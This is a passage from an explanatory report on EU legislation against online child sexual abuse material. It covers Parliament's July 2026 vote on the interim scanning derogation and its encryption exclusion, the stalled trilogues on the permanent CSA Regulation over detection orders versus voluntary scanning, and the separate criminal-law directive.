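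The Council of the EU's *Adoption of the Council's position at first reading* (2026) justified the hurry by noting that companies could no longer scan messages lawfully. But the EU treaties give Parliament three months to respond to a Council position, so LIBE could have examined the text in September, though supporters of scanning would have had to accept a longer gap in protection. The urgent procedure instead put the vote in the last plenary session before the summer break, a session many members miss.

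### The vote of 9 July

At second reading, the Council's text becomes law unless a majority of all members rejects or amends it. Parliament had 719 members that week, one fewer than its full 720, so rejecting or amending the text required 360 votes.

On 9 July, 314 members voted to reject the text, 276 voted against rejection and 17 abstained. Rejection needed 360 votes, so it failed by 46 despite having a majority of the votes cast. Another 112 members did not vote, which had the same effect as voting to keep the text. If they had split in the same proportions as those who took part, rejection would have passed with about 372 votes. They may not have split that way, but rejection needed the support of only 46 of them to pass.

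Three attempts to narrow the law failed for the same reason. EDRi published the counts.

| Proposal | For | Against | Short of 360 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the Council's text | 314 | 276 | 46 |
| Scan only specific suspects | 322 | 255 | 38 |
| Ban scanning for unknown CSAM | 345 | 237 | 15 |
| Ban scanning for grooming | 346 | 254 | 14 |

The two closest votes were on the techniques with the weakest evidence of accuracy. A clear majority of those voting wanted companies to stop using classifiers on private messages, but companies may now use them until 2028.

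One change did reach 360 votes, so the law no longer applies to messages "to which end-to-end encryption is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" extend the exclusion to client-side scanning, in which a phone scans a message before encrypting it. If more services adopt end-to-end encryption, the law will apply to fewer messages.

Parliament then voted on whether to reject the amended text, with 276 members in favour of rejection, 286 against and 30 abstaining, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026). In *EU Parliament greenlights Chat Control 1.0*, Breyer (2026) stressed that a majority of those voting had opposed the law. That was true of the Council's version, but once Parliament had amended the text to protect encryption, rejection no longer had even a simple majority.

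In its *Opinion of the Commission* (2026) of 15 July, the European Commission accepted the exclusion as part of an exceptional, temporary measure, although it wanted clearer wording. The Council also accepted the exclusion. The new derogation applies from 31 July 2026 to 3 April 2028. Companies' first reports are due about six months after the start date and must again include error rates for each technique.

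Neither side was fully satisfied. The EPP headlined its press release *Immediate restoration of child protection online is essential* and promised to keep "fighting for more". EDRi welcomed the protection of encryption but still regards the law as mass surveillance, because it lets companies scan the messages of people who are not suspected of anything. According to the law's own preamble, scanning interferes with the privacy of all users of these services.

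EDRi's complaint about procedure is strongest on the timing and the decision to bypass LIBE, which were political choices, whereas the treaties apply the 360-vote threshold to every second reading. Even so, the Cyprus Mail's *Only one Cyprus MEP votes against controls on chat platforms* (2026) called the procedures "Byzantine-like".

### How the bureau voted

Before adopting its narrower position on 11 March, Parliament voted down a motion to reject the extension, by 435 votes to 172 with 14 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2026) show that all four LIBE vice-chairs supported the motion and Zarzalejos did not. The table lists their votes alongside their groups' votes on the urgent procedure in July.

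| Member | Outright rejection, 11 March | Group's vote on urgency in July |
|---|---|---|
| Javier Zarzalejos | Did not vote in favour | EPP: 172 for, 1 against, 2 abstentions |
| Marina Kaljurand | In favour | Socialists: 80 for, 39 against, 5 abstentions |
| Charlie Weimers | In favour | Conservatives: 17 for, 52 against, 2 abstentions |
| Alessandro Zan | In favour | Socialists: 80 for, 39 against, 5 abstentions |
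| Estrella Galán | In favour | The Left: 0 for, 29 against, 1 abstention |

Kaljurand and Zan broke with their group in March. 18 Socialists supported outright rejection and 95 opposed it, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*. Weimers also voted with a small minority of the Conservatives, while Galán voted with nearly all of The Left.

The July totals are a weaker guide to individual votes. Zarzalejos almost certainly supported the urgent procedure and Galán almost certainly did not, if they took part. The Socialists and Conservatives were too divided for their totals to show how Kaljurand, Zan or Weimers voted.

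## The permanent regulation on detecting child sexual abuse

The Commission proposed the CSA Regulation on 11 May 2022 as a permanent law to follow the interim derogation. Opponents call it "Chat Control 2.0". Parliament and the Council have since agreed on much of it, but at the start of December 2026 they still disagreed about when a company may or must search private messages for CSAM.

### The 2022 proposal

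The proposal covers hosting services, such as cloud storage and social media, as well as messaging and email. Each company would assess how likely offenders are to use its service to share CSAM or groom children, and then take steps to reduce the risk. If a significant risk remained, a national authority could ask a court or an independent administrative body for a detection order, which would require the company to search for CSAM or grooming. The search could cover every user of the service, including those not under suspicion.

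Companies would report what they found to a new agency, the EU Centre. The Centre would keep databases of known material, filter out baseless reports and pass the rest to national police and Europol. Authorities could also order companies to remove CSAM or block access to it.

Detection orders could cover end-to-end encrypted messages, but only through client-side scanning, which takes place on users' own devices. Anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that a group of cryptography and security researchers argued in 2021 that such scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across every device. In an April 2023 opinion, the Council's own legal service considered it unlawful to scan people's communications without suspicion, according to Meister's *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (2026).

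### Two rival mandates

LIBE appointed Zarzalejos as rapporteur in October 2022. A year later he and the shadow rapporteurs agreed on a text that kept detection orders but ruled out scanning everyone. LIBE adopted it on 14 November 2023 by 51 votes to 2, with 1 abstention. The members elected in 2024 inherited it as Parliament's mandate.

Under that mandate, only a court could issue a detection order. The order would have to target individual users or a specific group, such as a channel's subscribers, and there would have to be "reasonable grounds of suspicion" that they were linked to CSAM, according to a comparison by the Council of the EU (2026). The link could be indirect, which leaves courts some room for interpretation. An order would also be possible only if the company's own preventive measures had fallen short and the court found the order necessary and proportionate.

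National governments took two more years to reach a position. The mandate their ambassadors agreed on 26 November 2025 contained no detection orders. Instead, it would permanently allow the voluntary scanning that companies could do under the interim derogation. It kept the rest of the Commission's proposed structure, including risk assessments, removal orders and the EU Centre, according to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*.

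| Question | Parliament, 2023 | Council, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Must companies search private messages? | Yes, if a court orders it | No, but they may |
| Whose messages? | Specific users or groups under suspicion | Any user of a service that chooses to scan |
| What can they look for? | Known and new CSAM | Known and new CSAM, and grooming |
| End-to-end encrypted messages | Outside the scope of detection | Outside the scope of detection |
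| What must the Commission review within three years? | Whether orders could cover grooming | Whether to introduce detection obligations |

According to Paulic's *Political negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament*, Commissioner Brunner told LIBE on 4 December 2025 that the Council's mandate disappointed him and he preferred Parliament's. By late 2026, however, the Commission was backing the Council's wish to make voluntary scanning permanent.

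### The case for each model

Parliament's negotiators make a legal argument. Markéta Gregorová, the Czech Pirate Party member who represents the Greens in the talks, says that any law allowing mass surveillance would fail in court. The Council's lawyers gave her some support in June 2026, when they objected to a compromise on voluntary scanning because it still involved a general search of private communications. They saw no problem with voluntary searches of public content. Parliament's model would also reach companies that would never scan by choice.

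Governments worry that targeted searches would find too little. A court needs grounds for suspicion before it can order a search, but police often first learn of a suspect from a company that scanned everyone's messages. Parliament's model has no good replacement for those leads. Meister reported from leaked minutes that governments also have "clear doubts" about whether the orders would be practical. If police already suspect someone, they can request that person's data from the company and examine it themselves.

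The Council's model exposes people to searches when nobody suspects them of anything, and the Commission could not establish in its evaluation that this was proportionate. The model also makes the protection of children depend on company policy, since a company could decline to scan or stop at any time. In November 2026 the Commission's representative told governments that legal uncertainty kept some companies from searching on a large scale across the EU. A permanent law would help reduce that uncertainty, but it would not oblige a reluctant company to start scanning.

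Child-protection groups mostly want voluntary scanning to continue. A coalition of child rights advocates, which the children's network Eurochild quoted in December 2025, called for a permanent legal basis covering every form of abuse, including grooming. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, argued that matching known images is effective and preserves privacy. That argument does not extend to the classifiers that detect new images and grooming, which are less accurate.

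### Six trilogues

The first trilogue, on 9 December 2025, was short, and the two sides mainly presented their mandates (Agence Europe, *Online child sexual abuse material*, 2025). On 27 January, Zarzalejos told LIBE that both sides wanted to "reach an agreement as quickly as possible", according to Agence Europe's *Javier Zarzalejos reports “remarkable progress” in recent European Parliament/EU Council negotiations*.

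The negotiators began with the easier parts. The second trilogue, in February, covered the EU Centre; the third, in April, covered risk assessment; and the fourth, on 11 May, covered orders to remove or block material. On 6 May, Zarzalejos told LIBE that the two sides were cooperating well but were still "far apart" on detection. He defended detection orders as "a truly exceptional last resort instrument", according to Agence Europe's *‘CSAM’ Regulation*. António Tânger Corrêa, a Portuguese member of the Patriots, warned against permanent monitoring of private communications. Zarzalejos replied that nothing in Parliament's position amounted to general monitoring, which EU law forbids.

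Later in May, Cyprus, which then chaired the Council, proposed separate rules for public and private content (Council of the EU (2026)). Under the proposal, companies could search private content on their own initiative if they notified the EU Centre, and national authorities could suspend the searches. Authorities could also order searches of specific users. Cyprus did not call these users "suspects", to avoid interfering with criminal law. Parliament remained very critical of voluntary searches of private content, even searches for known images.

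Cyprus had hoped for a final agreement before July, but the fifth trilogue, on 29 June, left detection unresolved. Ireland then took over the Council presidency. At the sixth trilogue, on 29 September, negotiators agreed on the EU Centre's tasks but again failed to agree on private messages, according to *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026).

### What the negotiators have settled

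The provisions on the EU Centre are the largest finished part of the regulation. The Centre will be able to search public content on its own initiative for both known and new CSAM, whereas Parliament had asked for searches for known material only. The Centre may not forward or keep "manifestly unfounded" reports, and Europol will have to justify each request for personal data. A fundamental rights officer will work inside the Centre, and an expert chosen by Parliament will sit on its management board without a vote. EU institutions will choose the Centre's location in a separate procedure.

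The two sides have also agreed that authorities should be able to order companies to remove CSAM and internet providers to block it. According to the Council of the EU's note on the fourth trilogue, an authority must normally warn a company 12 hours before sending its first removal order, and the company must wait nine weeks before telling the user about the removal. The law will treat manuals on how to find, groom and abuse children as CSAM. It will exclude ordinary phone calls and text messages for now, but in June the negotiators had not yet decided whether to exclude audio from other services.

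The question of encryption seemed settled by the summer. A June progress note, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), recorded a provisional agreement that the law would not weaken encryption or require companies to decrypt messages. Encrypted services would still have other duties, such as assessing risks. France later presented the decision not to scan encrypted messages as a concession by governments to Parliament. At the end of November, a new Irish proposal put part of this agreement in doubt.

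Negotiators were further from agreement on age verification. The Council of the EU wanted to require it for messaging services where adults might groom children, while Parliament wanted to let companies decide. In late June the Council still described this as a political question, and it is unclear whether negotiators have resolved it since.

### The dispute over detection

Parliament's negotiators have shown some flexibility on voluntary scanning. In July they signalled that they could accept it alongside detection orders if both targeted specific people and had safeguards. In September they wanted to limit voluntary searches to known images in the EU Centre's database, and to require companies to connect to that database before searching. Under the September position, most current scanning for new images and grooming would have to stop.

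The two sides also disagree about who should issue orders. Parliament wants courts to authorise detection, while the September talks also considered administrative authorities. Parliament is willing to let administrative authorities order companies to remove CSAM, but it wants the authorities that apply the regulation to be functionally independent. The Council rejects that requirement because some governments may give the job to the police.

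The order's target matters even more. An order against one user affects that person and the people they write to. An order against a group could cover everyone in a large channel. An order against part of a service could cover all its unencrypted private messages, which would be hard to distinguish from the general scanning that Parliament set out to prevent.

The Council and Parliament also disagreed about timing, which could affect how much protection children receive in the first few years. In June the Council wanted voluntary scanning to start as soon as the law entered into force, most other provisions after two years and companies' reporting duties after four. Parliament wanted orders and the EU Centre to start after nine months and almost everything else immediately.

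### Search plans

Under the Irish presidency, negotiators began discussing a requirement that companies have a "search plan" to scan private content, whether voluntarily or under an order. The plan would apparently describe the technology a company uses to find CSAM and its safeguards against errors. Searches could target "specific parts" of a service or, "where possible", individual users.

Governments were unsure what this meant. Rudl reported that Germany's negotiators rejected search plans before the September trilogue partly because they did not understand the term. Patrick Breyer, the former Pirate MEP, called the proposed compromise a "dirty deal" to legalise mass scanning permanently, and praised Parliament for standing firm (Breyer (2026), in *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update*).

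His concern is well founded, because a plan could make scanning more accurate and transparent without limiting it to people under suspicion. A company could also use the words "where possible" to argue that it could not target individuals. The presidency wanted companies to find at least as much CSAM as they do now, which would be very difficult if they could no longer scan most of their users.

According to *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026), the presidency reported after the trilogue that some governments might accept search plans and checks after the event. But the presidency insisted that the rules must not prevent or delay voluntary scanning, which would probably rule out requiring a court or regulator to approve a plan first.

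### From October to December 2026

The presidency had not scheduled another trilogue by the beginning of October, but it later set one for 8 December. It acknowledged that it had no mandate to accept Parliament's targeted orders for private messages. Some governments opposed orders against specific users, while others opposed any order that would lead to indiscriminate scanning.

A German diplomatic cable of 18 November shows how far most governments were from Parliament. At least nine wanted to let companies look for known images, new images and grooming. France and Hungary would not accept a law that left out grooming. Several other countries supported searches for known and new images, and some wanted searches for known images only. Spain's representative said civil society groups had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. That finding is a strong reason to search public content,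 which the two sides largely agree on, but a weaker reason to scan private messages.

The cable also reported that the shadow rapporteurs refused to support compromises the Irish presidency had reached with Zarzalejos. According to Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, the presidency was therefore considering involving the leaders of Parliament's political groups. Gregorová said she was worried about an attempt to bypass the shadow rapporteurs. The presidency denied contacting the group leaders.

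A further Council document leaked on 1 December. Reuter (2026) reported in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that the document raised the possibility of keeping voluntary scanning and adding broader detection orders. Konstantin Macher of Digitale Gesellschaft, a German digital rights group, called this "laughable". He argued that offering both was no compromise, because Parliament had asked for targeted measures instead of mass surveillance.

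The Irish proposal would also remove the express protection for end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that companies could then introduce client-side scanning voluntarily. The interim derogation prevents this by excluding encrypted messages, but a promise not to force companies to decrypt messages would not.

Nearly 600 security and privacy scientists urged governments to abandon indiscriminate scanning (Breyer, 2026, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*). The ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss a new negotiating mandate, but what they decided is unclear. Reuter thought the talks were far from certain to finish on 8 December as planned.

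If Parliament and the Council fail to agree, companies can still scan unencrypted messages under the interim derogation until 3 April 2028. This gives both sides more time, but it probably helps the Council more, since the derogation already allows most of what governments want to make permanent.

### Zarzalejos as negotiator

Zarzalejos has said he wants permanent rules quickly, with detection orders only as a last resort and no general monitoring. His clearest success is the 2023 mandate, for which he persuaded nearly the whole committee to support a text on a subject that divided national governments for another two years. In the trilogues he also secured the EU Centre's power to search public content, one of Parliament's additions.

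His public statements have followed the mandate closely. The German cable is the main evidence that he may have been willing to go further in private. It deserves some weight, but it relays the account of a presidency that had reason to portray the shadow rapporteurs as the obstacle, and the terms of the reported compromises are not public. The account is at least plausible, because the EPP voted almost unanimously in July to speed up the return of voluntary scanning.

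A rapporteur has to explore compromises, and Zarzalejos could not have delivered a deal alone, because LIBE and the plenary would both have to approve it. This gives the shadow rapporteurs considerable influence as long as their groups support them. If the group leaders withdrew that support, the shadow rapporteurs could no longer block an agreement, so an appeal to the leaders could succeed.

Campaigners have mostly commented on the law rather than on Zarzalejos. Child-protection groups are disappointed with how the mandate he negotiated handles grooming, while privacy campaigners now want Parliament to hold to the mandate's limits on scanning. The Bar Association would go further than the mandate and restrict searches to known material and to individual suspects whose search a judge has approved.

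### The criminal-law directive

The revised directive on child sexual abuse, a separate proposal, has moved much faster than the CSA Regulation. Parliament and the Council agreed on the directive on 22 June 2026. Unlike the regulation, which sets duties for companies, it specifies which acts member states must treat as crimes. It updates a 2011 law to cover new technological offences, including those involving AI tools for generating abuse material, and gives prosecutors more time to bring cases (European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026)).

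The directive avoids the dispute over scanning. ECLAG (2026), a coalition of child-protection groups, called the deal a "landmark agreement". LIBE was due to endorse it on 4 November, according to the EPP Group's *Justice for child sexual abuse victims must not expire*. The plenary and the Council must then formally adopt it, and it is unclear whether either has done so. Member states must also write the new offences into their own criminal law before prosecutors can use them.
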